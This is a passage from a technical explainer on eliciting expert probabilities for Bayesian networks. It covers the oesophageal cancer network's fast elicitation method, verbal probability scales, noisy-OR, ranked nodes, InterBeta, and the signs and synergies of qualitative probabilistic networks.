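Each question had its own line, which prevented the spacing effect. The team put questions whose answers had to add up to 100% on the same page or on consecutive single-sided sheets. The experts could spread the sheets out on the table, start with the probabilities they found easiest and divide the rest among the others. The team also told them that rough answers were enough for now, because a later sensitivity analysis would show which numbers needed more care.

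The two experts discussed each question and marked the line together. They gave 150 to 200 probabilities an hour according to van der Gaag and colleagues' *How to Elicit Many Probabilities* (first published in 1999), and 150 to 175 according to the 2002 paper. The part of the network that describes the tumour took five interviews of about two hours each. These took place every two weeks over about two months according to the 1999 paper, but over fifteen months according to the 2001 report. In all the accounts, the elicitors spent about ten hours preparing for each interview, and the later accounts add two to five hours for processing the answers.

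The experts found this method much easier than any they had tried before. When they felt unsure, they thought in words, and in later interviews they increasingly wrote down numbers. But by the time they tried this method, they had had more than a year of practice with probabilities. Without a comparison group, we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the method rather than the practice.

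The answers also show how the experts used the scale. They asked for an extra label at 40% but gave that answer only seven times. They took "improbable" to mean 5% or less, because oncologists rarely tell a patient that something is impossible, and corrected for this by marking the line lower. Of the 900 probabilities in this part of the network, 312 were 0 and 100 were 1. The stage of the cancer follows by rule and accounts for 144 of these. In the other 268, the experts treated something as impossible or certain. A zero matters much more than a rough 15%, because no later evidence about a patient can raise it.

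### Where the words came from

Renooij and Witteman (1999), in *Talking probabilities*, developed the verbal labels in four studies. In the first, 53 students and staff listed the expressions they commonly use for degrees of probability. They produced 144 expressions, 95 of which were each listed by only one person. The researchers kept the seven most common, "possible", "probable", "improbable", "certain", "uncertain", "expected" and "impossible", and added "undecided" for the middle.

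In the second study, 95 students ranked these eight expressions. Without context, almost all gave similar rankings. When the expressions appeared in medical sentences, 20 of 43 students seem to have ranked the sentences by how true they were. One of them gave the top rank to "improbable" in a sentence saying it was improbable that someone with tonsillitis has no sore throat.

The third study measured the distances between the expressions. Students compared all 28 pairs, marking a 10-centimetre line to show how similar the two expressions in each pair were. A statistical technique called multidimensional scaling then found the positions along a single line that fitted these judgements best. With "impossible" at −1.5075 and "certain" at 1.2738, the researchers converted each position into a probability:

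probability = (position + 1.5075) / 2.7813.

"Improbable" was at −1.0610, which gives a probability of 0.16, and "expected" was at about 0.79. The final scale uses 15% and 75% for these labels. The researchers dropped "possible" because it was too close to "probable", and "undecided" because people didn't read it as the middle. They added "fifty-fifty" themselves, so it is the only label whose position doesn't come from the data.

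The fourth study tested whether a word and its number lead to the same decisions. Participants decided, for example, whether to prescribe a drug when an allergy was "improbable" or had a probability of 15%. In five of the six situations, their decisions clearly depended on the probability and not on whether it was given as a word or a number. The sixth fitted this pattern less well because participants reacted differently to "uncertain" and "25%".

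Witteman and Renooij later tested the complete scale on 107 students, using eight questions with known answers, such as the chance that two people in a class of twenty share a birthday. Half of the students used the scale with words and numbers, and half used it with numbers only. The two groups did not differ significantly in accuracy. Students who had the words found the questions easier and were more certain of their answers. Among arts students, for example, certainty averaged 3.45 out of 5 with the words and 2.92 without them. Since the students with the words were no more accurate, their extra certainty is a mild form of the overconfidence that elicitors try to prevent.

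*Facilitating Sender-Receiver Agreement in Communicated Probabilities* reports an experiment in which 1,202 people interpreted probabilities given in words, numbers or both. Their interpretations agreed better with an official table of phrases and numerical ranges when numbers were included, and adding words to the numbers made no difference. The reason to use the double scale is therefore that it makes experts more willing to answer, which matters a great deal when there are hundreds of questions.

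### "Ten per cent worse off"

During the interviews, the experts began to skip questions by describing how one group of patients differed from another. For example, after giving the probabilities for how deeply a short, polyp-shaped tumour grows into the wall, on a scale from T1 to T4, they said that patients with ulcerating tumours of the same length were 10% worse off. The team called such statements trends and encouraged the experts to use more of them.

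To turn a trend into probabilities, the team agreed an interpretation with the experts: 10% of the patients at each depth would have been one level deeper if their tumour had been ulcerating. If x₁ to x₄ are the probabilities for polyp-shaped tumours, those for ulcerating tumours are

- y₁ = x₁ − 0.10x₁
- y₂ = x₂ − 0.10x₂ + 0.10x₁
- y₃ = x₃ − 0.10x₃ + 0.10x₂
- y₄ = x₄ + 0.10x₃

If the experts had given 0.30, 0.40, 0.20 and 0.10 for polyp-shaped tumours, the rule would give 0.27, 0.39, 0.22 and 0.12 for ulcerating ones. The new probabilities always add up to 1, because the probability taken from one level is added to the next.

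The experts gave trends for 12 of the 39 variables, and these supplied 241 of the 900 probabilities. Each trend spared the experts a whole row of answers, but carried over any errors in the row it started from. The team could check 23 of the 65 trends against hospital records. In nine, the records supported both the direction and the size of the change. In four others, a weaker change or one in the opposite direction fitted better. Many of these comparisons involved very few patients, so they are weak evidence against the experts, but they show that experts' judgements of direction also need checking.

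### How good the numbers were

The records contained enough information to estimate 368 of the 900 probabilities. The experts' figure fell within the 95% confidence interval of the estimate in 250 of these cases, or 68%. This is a fairly easy test, because the intervals were 25 percentage points wide on average, and if the experts had been exactly right, we would expect a share closer to 95%. However, the team's formula works poorly for small groups. If none of the patients in a group had a certain feature, the interval has no width, and an expert who sensibly said 2% counts as wrong.

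The team also tested whether the network could predict the stage of a patient's cancer from symptoms and test results. In the 1999 paper, the stage with the highest probability matched the recorded one for 94 of 155 patients, or 61%. The 2002 paper reports an initial result of 80 of 156, or 51%, and a later one of 132 of 156, or 85%. The team describes in detail how it got from 80 to 132, but doesn't explain the drop from 94 to 80.

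First, the team corrected the records. The experts acknowledged that the recorded stage had been wrong for 10 patients. For some others, the record combined test results from before surgery with a stage determined afterwards. Second, the team added three diagnostic test variables that were missing from the network. Two of them were for cancer in the lymph nodes near the coeliac trunk, an artery in the upper abdomen. Many records included whether the cancer had reached these nodes but not how the doctors knew, and the team entered this information as a test result.

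The 2001 report gives both sets of results by stage:

| Recorded stage | Correct at first | Correct after the changes |
|---|---|---|
| I | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| IIA | 34 of 37 | 37 of 38 |
| IIB | 0 of 6 | 0 of 4 |
| III | 24 of 44 | 35 of 47 |
| IVA | 6 of 42 | 35 of 39 |
| IVB | 14 of 25 | 23 of 26 |

Stage IVA accounts for 29 of the 52 additional correct predictions, so most of the improvement came from information about the spread of the cancer that the network hadn't been able to use before. The experts' probabilities were still their rough first answers. The team found the problems by studying the same patients it used for the second test, so 85% is probably higher than the network would achieve with new patients. Still, always choosing the most common stage would have been right for only 47 patients, or 30%.

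Wang and colleagues point out that a network can do well because its experts know a lot, even if the elicitation method is poor. The 85% is therefore evidence for the oncologists' knowledge, the graph and the method together. It does show that numbers given at about one every 20 seconds can be good enough for a useful model.

### Asking several experts

The two oncologists agreed on each answer by talking it over. This lets experts share what they know, but Renooij warns that one person may dominate the discussion or people may feel pressure to conform. Two widely used protocols try to keep the discussion while limiting these effects. In SHELF, the Sheffield Elicitation Framework, experts write down their judgements privately. A facilitator then shows the answers to the group and leads a discussion, and the experts agree on one distribution that a rational, impartial observer might hold after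 listening to them. In IDEA ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate"), the experts also answer privately and discuss the results, but each then answers again in private, and the analyst averages the second answers.

Asking experts for estimates and intervals in two rounds takes a lot of time. The British pollinator model that Blomaard and colleagues describe needed only 32 probabilities, but each expert had to give 192 numbers, for a total of 1,920. The same procedure for the 900 probabilities in the oesophagus network would require 5,400 answers from each expert. Even at 150 answers an hour, this would take 36 hours, without any time for discussion.

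### Are the numbers really the bottleneck?

Van der Gaag and colleagues call the numbers the hardest and most time-consuming part of building their network. Their own records of interview time give a more complicated picture:

| Task | Source | Time with the experts |
|---|---|---|
| Drawing the graph | 1999 paper | about 70 to 100 hours, spread over two years |
| Drawing the graph | 2002 paper | 11 interviews of two to four hours, or 22 to 44 hours |
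| Trying the standard methods | all accounts | more than a year, on and off; hours not given |
| Giving 900 probabilities | 2001 and 2002 papers | five interviews of about two hours, or 10 hours |

The two accounts give different times for the graph, but in both the graph took at least twice as long as the probabilities did with the fast method. The comparison isn't quite fair, though, because the graph interviews seem to have covered the whole network of more than 70 variables, while the ten hours spent on probabilities covered only the part about the tumour. At the same pace, all 4,000 probabilities in the whole network would take about 44 hours, which is well below the 1999 figure for the graph and equal to the top of the range in the 2002 paper.

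The elicitors also spent 60 to 75 hours preparing and processing five interviews, which is six or seven hours for each hour with the experts. They spent most of it writing out questions, which a model builder can do without taking up the experts' time.

Numbers are therefore not always the bottleneck they are usually said to be. Rough numbers are not much of one once the experts have a format they can work with, and they may take less of the experts' time than the graph does. Careful numbers take longer because lotteries, intervals and repeated rounds all multiply the number of answers. Even with the fast method, the oncologists gave only 659 of the 900 probabilities, and the team calculated the other 241 from trends.

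## Asking for a few numbers and calculating the rest

When the oncologists said that one group of patients was 10% worse off than another, the team calculated a row of the table from a row it already had. Other methods calculate most of a table this way, applying a rule to a few well-chosen numbers from the expert. Each rule assumes something about how the parents combine, and the calculated entries are only as accurate as that assumption.

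### Noisy-OR

The best-known rule, noisy-OR, applies to a yes/no effect with yes/no causes. Suppose a model includes two causes of a cough, pneumonia and bronchitis. Each cause has a strength, p, the chance that it produces a cough by itself. The rule assumes that the causes succeed or fail independently, and that a patient has no cough only if every cause that is present fails.

Patients also cough for reasons that the model leaves out, such as smoke or an allergy. The rule covers these with a leak, the probability of a cough when none of the modelled causes is present. The formula is

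Pr(effect) = 1 − (1 − leak) × (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × …,

with one factor for each cause that is present. If pneumonia has a strength of 0.6, bronchitis 0.5 and the leak is 0.1, three numbers give the whole table:

| Pneumonia | Bronchitis | Calculation | Probability of a cough |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | the leak | 0.10 |
| yes | no | 1 − 0.9 × 0.4 | 0.64 |
| no | yes | 1 − 0.9 × 0.5 | 0.55 |
| yes | yes | 1 − 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.5 | 0.82 |

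Two causes need three numbers instead of four, which is a small reduction, but five causes need six instead of 32, and ten need 11 instead of 1,024. The questions are also easier to picture, because the expert thinks about one cause at a time and assumes everything else is normal.

*Surjective Independence of Causal Influences for Local Bayesian Network Structures* sets out the assumption more formally. Each parent acts through its own hidden mechanism, whose state depends on no other parent, and the mechanisms together determine the effect. In noisy-OR, the effect occurs if at least one mechanism is on. Noisy-MAX extends this to variables with several ordered values by taking the highest value any mechanism produces.

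### The cause alone, or the cause with everything else

In the example, pneumonia has a strength of 0.6, but 64% of patients with pneumonia and no bronchitis cough. The extra four points come from patients whose pneumonia didn't make them cough but whose allergy or smoky kitchen did. The elicitor therefore has to choose between two questions:

- How likely is a cough if the patient has pneumonia and nothing else that could cause one? The answer is 0.6.
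- How likely is a cough if the patient has pneumonia but no bronchitis, and any causes outside the model may also be at work? The answer is 0.64.

Francisco Díez proposed using the answer to the question about the cause alone, and Max Henrion the answer that includes the background. Either works, because the model builder can convert one into the other using 1 − 0.64 = (1 − 0.1) × (1 − 0.6). But if the expert gives answers of 0.64 and 0.55, which include the background, and the model builder enters them as strengths, the calculation counts the leak three times. The probability for a patient with both diseases then comes out as 1 − 0.9 × 0.36 × 0.45, or about 0.85, instead of 0.82. The error grows with the number of causes, and with five causes of strength 0.2, the same mistake gives 83% instead of 71%.

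In an experiment that compared the two questions, people gave more accurate answers about the cause alone than about the cause with the background included. One might expect the opposite, because a doctor sees the combined effect in patients and a registry would count it, while to judge the cause alone she has to subtract the coughs that would have happened anyway. The same experiment found that noisy-OR questions produced more accurate numbers than asking for the full table, provided that the effect followed the noisy-OR rule.

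### Causes that interfere with each other

The small network of treatment, second illness and recovery doesn't follow the rule, because noisy-OR only allows causes that raise the probability of the effect, and a second illness lowers the probability of recovery. The usual fix is to treat the absence of a second illness as the cause. The leak is then 0.4, the recovery rate of untreated patients who have a second illness. Treatment alone raises the recovery rate to 0.6, and having no second illness alone raises it to 0.5.

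From these three numbers, noisy-OR gives a recovery rate of 1 − 0.6 × (0.4/0.6) × (0.5/0.6), or 0.67, for treated patients without a second illness, but the rate in the table is 0.9. Noisy-OR underestimates the rate because the treatment helps far more when the patient has no other illness, and the rule cannot represent this kind of interaction, called a synergy. The error can be more extreme, as when two drugs are harmless separately but dangerous together. Both drugs then have a strength of zero, so noisy-OR treats the combination as harmless too.

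Maaskant and Druzdzel's *An Independence of Causal Interactions Model for Opposing Influences* extends the rule to inhibitors, which can block an effect whatever caused it. Their DeMorgan gate multiplies the noisy-OR result by 1 − d for each inhibitor that is present, where d is its chance of blocking the effect. If a cough medicine has a d of 0.5, a patient with both pneumonia and bronchitis who takes it coughs with probability 0.82 × 0.5 = 0.41. An expert can judge how well the medicine works only when something is causing a cough, so the elicitor asks how likely a patient with pneumonia is to cough after taking it. If the answer is 0.32, compared with 0.64 without the medicine, d is 1 − 0.32/0.64 = 0.5.

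Treating the second illness as an inhibitor brings the calculated recovery rates closer to the table, but they still don't all match. Among untreated patients, the illness lowers recovery from 0.5 to 0.4, so d is 0.2. The calculated rate for treated patients with a second illness is then 0.72, but the table has 0.6. If the elicitor asks about treated patients instead, d is 0.33, and the calculated rate for untreated patients with a second illness is 0.33, not 0.4.

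Another remedy is to group the interacting parents. *Surjective Independence of Causal Influences for Local Bayesian Network Structures* gives an example in which either heavy rain or strong wind may be enough to reduce foraging by honey bees. Experts can say this in ordinary conversation, and the model builder then gives rain and wind a single shared mechanism. In an example with six causes in three groups, the number of strengths falls from six to three. The simplest version gives the same probability to every combination that sets off the same mechanisms, so rain with wind gets the same probability as rain alone. If the experts don't accept that, the model builder has to ask for more numbers.

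### Testing the short questions

Maaskant and Druzdzel tested their gate on 24 graduate students, using the same approach as the cat-and-mouse game. Each student had 160 tries at a fictional device with four yes/no inputs and an output of success or failure. Two inputs raised the chance of success and two lowered it, with strengths that varied between students. Afterwards, each student did two tasks in random order. In one, they gave the full table of 16 probabilities. In the other, they said whether each input raised or lowered the chance of success and how strongly, and estimated the leak.

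The researchers compared both sets of answers with what each student had seen. The average error was 0.238 for the tables calculated from the short answers (five numbers and four directions) and 0.257 for the full tables of 16 numbers, a difference that was not statistically significant. But the device followed the DeMorgan rule, so the experiment shows only that people can answer the short questions. It provides little evidence about how often real causes follow that rule.

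The researchers excluded one student who seems to have confused the inputs that helped with those that hurt. They could spot this because they had a record of everything she had seen. A real elicitation would have no such record, and reversing the direction of one input would distort every row in which that input matters.

There is less evidence about real networks. *An Empirical Study of the Use of the Noisy-Or Model* notes that noisy-OR is widely recommended in the literature, but that little has been written about its effect on a network's performance. Blomaard and colleagues describe a test on a network for the early detection of classical swine fever in pigs. A leaky noisy-OR version needed 348 parameters instead of 470, a saving of only about a quarter, which is much less than the comparison of six numbers with 32 would suggest. The researchers cautiously concluded that the method was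 usable for diagnosis. Blomaard and colleagues also report a study of three existing networks, in two of which noisy-MAX fitted up to half of the tables well. The other tables would need a different rule or direct questions. Careless use of noisy-OR can also make a network's output probabilities poorly calibrated.

### Ranked nodes

Noisy-OR needs variables with a natural "absent" state. Many variables that experts care about, such as the quality of a team's cooperation, run from low to high instead. Fenton, Neil and Caballero introduced the ranked nodes method for such variables in 2007.

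*Issues in the Probability Elicitation Process of Expert-Based Bayesian Networks*, by Nunes, Barbosa and colleagues, explains the method with a model in which teamwork depends on autonomy, cohesion and collaboration. If each variable can be low, medium or high, the method gives each value an equal part of a scale from 0 to 1, so low covers 0 to 1/3, medium 1/3 to 2/3, and high 2/3 to 1. The expert then supplies a weight for each parent and a spread, which measures how uncertain the result is when the values of all the parents are known.

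Take a team with low autonomy, medium cohesion and high collaboration, and suppose that collaboration counts three times as much as either of the others. Using the middle of each range, the weighted mean is

(1 × 0.167 + 1 × 0.5 + 3 × 0.833) / 5 = 0.633.

The method centres a normal curve on 0.633 and cuts it off at 0 and 1. With a standard deviation of 0.2, about 7% of the area lies in the low range, 52% in the medium range and 41% in the high range, and these figures become the row of the table. This example uses the middle of each range, whereas software usually averages over many points in it. Three weights and a standard deviation replace the 54 probabilities that a table of this size would otherwise need.

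A weighted mean lets a strong parent make up for a weak one, which is wrong if one bad factor is enough to spoil the result. The method therefore also offers a weighted minimum, which gives extra weight to whichever parent pulls the result down most, and a weighted maximum, which gives extra weight to whichever pulls it up most. If all three parents in the example have a weight of 3, the centre of the curve is 0.5 with the mean, 0.37 with the minimum and 0.63 with the maximum.

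To choose between them, the elicitor can ask for the most likely quality of teamwork when each parent is at one of its extremes, which takes eight questions. If raising one parent in an otherwise poor team helps more than lowering one parent in an otherwise excellent team hurts, the maximum fits best. Setting the weights and the spread takes trial and error, and Nunes and colleagues knew of no guidelines for it. An expert may also be sure about teams that are good or bad in every respect and much less sure about mixed ones, which a single spread cannot represent.

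### Filling in between two rows

An expert may find it easier to describe two extreme cases than to choose weights and a spread. InterBeta, an interpolation method that Blomaard and colleagues tested and extended, starts by fitting a beta distribution to the row in which every parent has its best value and another to the row in which every parent has its worst. A beta distribution is a curve between 0 and 1 with two shape parameters, α and β. Increasing α moves the curve towards 1, and increasing β moves it towards 0.

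Every other row gets a weight W between 0 (the worst row) and 1 (the best), and its parameters are

α = W × α_best + (1 − W) × α_worst,

with the same formula for β. Suppose the best row has α = 4 and β = 1, and the worst has α = 1 and β = 4. These are the method's default curves, and with three values they give the worst row probabilities of 80% for low, 19% for medium and 1% for high. A team with one parent at its best, two at their worst and equal weights has W = 1/3, so α = 2 and β = 3. Its probabilities are 41%, 48% and 11%.

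The weighted sum algorithm averages the probabilities themselves. For each value of each parent, the expert imagines the values of the other parents that most naturally go with it and gives the probabilities for that familiar case. She also gives each parent a weight, and the algorithm calculates each remaining row as a weighted average of the cases she described for that row's parent values. If teams are usually low, medium or high on all factors at once, she has to describe only three kinds of team.

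The choice of what to average makes a large difference. For the team with W = 1/3, a weighted average of the two extreme rows gives 53.9% for low, 18.5% for medium and 27.6% for high. Under the interpolated curve this is a middling team, whereas under the weighted average it is probably bad but possibly excellent. Only the expert can say which is closer to the truth, and neither method involves asking her directly.

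InterBeta's extreme rows can also be a problem, because the expert may never have seen a case where everything is at its worst. Blomaard and colleagues therefore tried letting the expert choose a fairly good row and a fairly bad row that she knows. Many such pairs worked about as well as the extremes, as long as the two rows were far enough apart. When one parent had much more influence than the others, that parent needed to be at its best in the good row and at its worst in the bad row.

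### Effects that rise and then fall

Ranked nodes and InterBeta assume that a higher value of a parent always pushes the result in the same direction. This is false for team size, for example, if medium-sized teams work best. Whatever weight team size has, the weighted mean puts the result for a medium-sized team between the results for a small one and a large one. The model builder could replace team size with a variable that records only whether the size is suitable. But if the model also uses team size to predict cost, which rises steadily with it, the model needs the original variable as well.

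Reordering doesn't help when the direction of one parent's effect depends on another parent. If a drug helps patients with one form of a disease and harms patients with another, no single weight or strength describes its effect, and the expert has to give the probabilities for the two groups separately.

### Comparing the rules with full tables

Blomaard and colleagues tested how closely several rules could reproduce tables that experts had already filled in completely, for models of pollinators, food security and polar bears. The largest was a table about ice in the polar bear model. They measured how often each rule agreed with the experts about the most likely value in a row, and the average distance between the rows, using the same formula as I(s, p) in Cooke's calibration score:

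| Rule | Numbers the expert must give | Rows with the same most likely value | Average distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| InterBeta, best and worst rows only | 8 | 71% | 0.23 |
| InterBeta, plus a weight for each parent | 11 | 76% | 0.13 |
| InterBeta, plus a weight for each row | 78 | 82% | 0.03 |
| Ranked nodes | 16 | 57% | 0.35 |
| Functional interpolation, three versions | 32 | 61–71% | 0.25–0.38 |

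Functional interpolation requires experts to fill in a row for every combination of the parents' best and worst values. InterBeta with parent weights did better with 11 numbers, 96% fewer than the full table requires. The weights matter most when one parent has by far the strongest influence, as household income did in the food security model. Compared with the table that combined the experts' answers by performance, InterBeta gave the same most likely value in 42% of rows without parent weights and 83% with them.

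These figures are close to the best that each rule could do, because a computer searched for the inputs that reproduced the known table most closely. An expert would have to estimate the weights without seeing that table. The full tables aren't necessarily accurate, since the experts who filled them in may have been tired. Blomaard and colleagues suggest that a table calculated from a few careful answers could be more accurate, but they haven't tested this.

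Perkusich and colleagues compared the weighted sum algorithm with ranked nodes in a Brazilian software laboratory, using two models that estimate the value of proposed features and screen designs. The laboratory's experts said what result they expected in 15 hypothetical scenarios. The weighted sum algorithm matched their expectations in 13 scenarios and ranked nodes in 8. Baker had earlier compared the two methods with a single expert on software effort and also found the weighted sum algorithm more accurate, though ranked nodes took less work.

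The two rules were compared using different elicitation procedures. A facilitator worked with the experts in person on the weighted sums, while for ranked nodes the experts filled in spreadsheets remotely and specialists chose the functions. The expected results were the experts' own opinions, so a match shows that the model reflects what they believe, not that they are right.

Both models gave the highest ranking to the two screen designs the team had chosen, but their probabilities were often very different. For one rejected design, the weighted sum model gave a 77% chance of low value, while the ranked nodes model gave an 89% chance of high value. The weighted sum model also gave the two chosen designs a 21% chance of low value, 3% of medium and 76% of high. Averaging tends to produce this kind of gap in the middle. A team that only wants a shortlist could use either model, but one that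 multiplies the probabilities by costs could reach different decisions depending on which model it used.

The experts spent 93 minutes on the weighted sums for six tables in one model and 41 minutes on those for four tables in the other. For a table with two three-valued parents, the algorithm reduces the number of entries from 27 to 15. At the speed of the oesophagus interviews, experts could fill in six complete tables of that size in about an hour. The comparison is rough, because the oncologists had more than a year of practice and the software experts had a 20-minute introduction, but it suggests that model builders should ask for small tables in full and use the rules only for variables with many parents.

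## What an expert commits to by giving a sign

Noisy-OR, ranked nodes and InterBeta all assume that each parent pushes the effect in one direction. An expert can state that direction without giving a number, by putting a plus or a minus on the arrow. Michael Wellman gave these signs an exact meaning in the late 1980s, while he was building a medical planning program at MIT. He wanted the program, described in *Formulation of Tradeoffs in Planning Under Uncertainty* (Wellman, 1988), to use just the directions of the effects to reject senseless plans, such as operating only when a test suggests that surgery won't work. He called the resulting models qualitative probabilistic networks, which have a Bayesian network's graph with signs in place of numbers. Later work usually cites his 1990 article for the definition.

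### The definition for yes/no variables

A has a positive influence on B if

Pr(b | a, x) ≥ Pr(b | not a, x)

for every setting x of B's other parents. For a minus, ≥ becomes ≤, and for a zero it becomes =. A question mark covers every other case.

The recovery table satisfies this definition for the plus on A → B and the minus on C → B. Treatment (A) raises the recovery rate from 0.4 to 0.6 for patients with a second illness and from 0.5 to 0.9 for those without one. A second illness (C) lowers the rate from 0.9 to 0.6 with treatment and from 0.5 to 0.4 without it.

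Because the definition uses ≥ rather than >, a plus only means that treatment never makes recovery less likely. If treatment did nothing for patients with a second illness, the sign would still be a plus.

For yes/no variables, the sign is also the same in both directions. Among patients with the same second illness status, if treated patients recover more often than untreated ones, then those who recovered are more likely to have been treated than those who didn't. A doctor who confuses a conditional probability with its inverse will therefore still give the right sign, even though the number is wrong.

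### More than two values

When variables have several values, "more likely to be high" could mean a higher average, a higher median or something else, and these can disagree. Wellman wanted a definition that didn't depend on the scale. If more calcium in the blood raises some property of the heart, that should be true whether doctors measure calcium on an ordinary or a logarithmic scale. He therefore used stochastic dominance. A has a positive influence on B if, for every threshold t, every pair of values a₁ > a₂ and every setting x of the other parents,

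Pr(B ≥ t | a₁, x) ≥ Pr(B ≥ t | a₂, x).

Suppose that recovery can be absent, partial or full, and that the treatment is a risky operation:

| Recovery | With the operation | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| partial | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| full | 0.6 | 0.3 |

The operation doubles the chance of full recovery, but it lowers the chance of at least partial recovery from 0.9 to 0.8. Neither column dominates the other, so the correct sign is a question mark. If we score the three outcomes 0, 1 and 2, the operation has the higher average, 1.4 against 1.2. If partial recovery is nearly as good as full recovery and scores 1.8, the operation has the lower average, 1.56 against 1.68. One column dominates the other exactly when its average is at least as high on every scale that keeps the outcomes in the same order. A surgeon who says that the operation gives better results on the whole may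 be right, but that doesn't justify a plus.

### How many comparisons one sign contains

The number of inequalities a sign stands for grows with the number of other parents. In the HIV network of Druzdzel and van der Gaag, infection has three yes/no parents, and a plus sign on the influence of needle sharing stands for four inequalities, one for each combination of intercourse and condom use. With five yes/no parents, a sign stands for 16.

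In general, if the parent has k₁ values, the effect has k₀ values and the other parents have K combinations of values between them, Druzdzel and van der Gaag count

C(k₁, 2) × (k₀ − 1) × K

inequalities, where C(k₁, 2) is the number of pairs of the parent's values. Comparing adjacent values is enough, because if medium is at least as good as low and high is at least as good as medium, then high is at least as good as low. This leaves (k₁ − 1) × (k₀ − 1) × K. In the teamwork model, where three parents and the effect each have three values, a plus from collaboration stands for 54 inequalities, and 36 of them imply the rest. The signs of all three parents together stand for 108 adjacent comparisons, twice as many as the 54 probabilities the table needs.

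Wellman (2013) points out in *Qualitative Probabilistic Networks for Planning Under Uncertainty* that the signs on a variable's parents together put the table's probabilities in a partial order, which ranks some pairs of rows and leaves others open. A table with five yes/no parents has 32 probabilities, which form 496 pairs. Five signs determine the order within 211 of them. An expert who gives those five signs has therefore made 211 claims about groups of patients, most of which she has probably never considered.

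### Regardless of everything else

The hardest part of the definition for an expert is that the direction must be the same for every setting of the other parents. Feelders and van der Gaag give an example from a brain tumour network in *Learning Bayesian Network Parameters Under Order Constraints*, where a plus from tumour to coma means that a tumour makes coma more likely regardless of the patient's blood calcium level. Wellman required this because users apply a model to particular patients. If a plus only meant "on average", a doctor could not rely on it for a patient whose other conditions she knows.

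But an expert's experience is mostly of averages. Renooij and van der Gaag, in *Exploiting Non-monotonic Influences in Qualitative Belief Networks*, give an example from oesophageal cancer. The question is whether the cancer has reached the lymph nodes in the neck, given the position of the tumour and whether the cancer has spread to distant nodes or only to nearby ones:

| Position of the tumour | Spread to distant nodes | Spread to nearby nodes only |
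|---|---|---|
| lower two-thirds (90% of patients) | 0.35 | 0 |
| upper third (10% of patients) | 0.95 | 1 |

Averaged over all patients, distant spread raises the probability of cancer in the neck from 10% to 41%, so an oncologist who thinks of her patients in general would give a plus. For tumours in the upper third, however, the neck nodes are nearby, and distant spread lowers the probability slightly, from 100% to 95%. The correct sign is therefore a question mark, even though a plus would be right for nine patients out of ten.

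The average can also suggest the wrong sign when the true sign is clear. Suppose doctors gave the treatment in the A-B-C example to 27 of 30 patients with a second illness but only 7 of 70 without one. With the recovery rates from the table, 58% of the patients with a second illness would recover, compared with 54% of the others, because most of the first group had the treatment. A doctor judging from what she saw on the ward might conclude that a second illness helps recovery. The correct sign is still a minus, because a second illness lowers the recovery rate of treated and untreated patients alike.

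An elicitor can reduce this risk by asking for a counterexample, such as a type of patient for whom the treatment would make recovery less likely, because a single counterexample rules out a plus.

### How two parents act together

The signs on the arrows don't show whether two parents strengthen or weaken each other. Wellman added a second kind of judgement, the synergy, for this purpose. Two parents A and C have a positive additive synergy on B if, for every setting x of the other parents,

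Pr(b | a, c, x) + Pr(b | not a, not c, x) ≥ Pr(b | a, not c, x) + Pr(b | not a, c, x).

A positive additive synergy between A and C means that A raises the probability of B by more when C is present. If B has several values, the inequality must hold with B ≥ t in place of b for every threshold t. In the recovery example, the sums are 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1 and 0.9 + 0.4 = 1.3, so the synergy is negative. Treatment raises the probability of recovery by 40 percentage points for patients without a second illness and by 20 for those with one. In the HIV network, intercourse and condom use have a negative additive synergy, because a condom reduces the effect of intercourse on infection. That judgement commits the expert to two inequalities, one for people who share needles and one for people who don't.

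Product synergy concerns what one cause tells us about another once we know the effect. The most common pattern is explaining away. Druzdzel and Henrion (2013), in *Intercausal Reasoning with Uninstantiated Ancestor Nodes*, give the example of a good harvest, which could be due to fertiliser or good weather. The two are independent beforehand. But if we know that the crop was extremely good and then hear that the weather was too, it becomes less likely that the farmer used an efficient fertiliser. A and C have a negative product synergy given b if

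Pr(b | a, c, x) × Pr(b | not a, not c, x) ≤ Pr(b | a, not c, x) × Pr(b | not a, c, x).

Each value of the effect has its own product synergy. In the example, the products for patients who recover are 0.30 and 0.36, so the synergy is negative. For patients who don't recover, the products are 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20 and 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06, so the synergy is positive. Among patients who don't recover, 73% of those with a second illness had the treatment, compared with 44% of those without one. The second illness explains why a patient didn't recover, which makes it less likely that the patient went untreated.

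An expert who accepts noisy-OR has already answered all of these questions. In the cough example, the additive synergy is negative, because 0.82 + 0.10 is less than 0.64 + 0.55. Given a cough, the product synergy is also negative. Given no cough, both products are 0.162 and the synergy is zero, so the absence of a cough creates no link between pneumonia and bronchitis. Druzdzel and Henrion show that the two product synergies have these signs in every noisy-OR table.

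Product synergy also has a trap. Druzdzel and Henrion constructed an example in which a third cause affects the result:

| Third cause | Both causes | Only the first | Only the second | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| present | 0.99 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| absent | 0.99 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| unknown (50% chance) | 0.99 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 |

The products are 0.594 and 0.64 when the third cause is known to be present, and 0 and 0.04 when it is known to be absent, so the first two causes explain each other away in both cases. When nobody knows whether the third cause is present, the products are 0.297 and 0.25, and one cause makes the other more likely. Product synergy in noisy-OR tables doesn't have this problem, and neither do signs on arrows or additive synergies. To avoid it, Druzdzel and Henrion proposed a stricter definition of product synergy, which requires the inequality to hold whatever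 the probability of the third cause. An expert would probably struggle to check that by intuition.

### The number of questions

Renooij and van der Gaag specify an additive synergy for every pair of parents, and a product synergy for each value of the effect. With a yes/no effect, each pair therefore adds three questions:

| Yes/no parents | Signs only | Signs and all synergies | Probabilities in the table |
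|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 5 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 12 | 8 |
| 5 | 5 | 35 | 32 |
| 6 | 6 | 51 | 64 |
| 10 | 10 | 145 | 1,024 |

When a variable has five parents or fewer, a complete set of signs and synergies takes more questions than the probability table it is meant to replace. For these small tables, asking only for the signs on the arrows and the synergies the model will use takes fewer questions.

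### When no sign fits

A question mark can mean that the expert doesn't know the direction, or that she knows the direction changes. Renooij and van der Gaag argue that a model should distinguish these, because an expert who knows when an influence reverses has given useful information. In their example, the expert would name the tumour's position as the variable that decides the direction. The additive synergy of position and spread is positive, since 0.35 + 1 is greater than 0 + 0.95. This is enough to determine that the sign for distant spread is plus when the tumour is in the lower two-thirds and minus when it is in the upper third. In his paper on planning, Wellman writes a condition beside the sign in such cases. For example, a positive test result makes disease more likely only if somebody has done the test.

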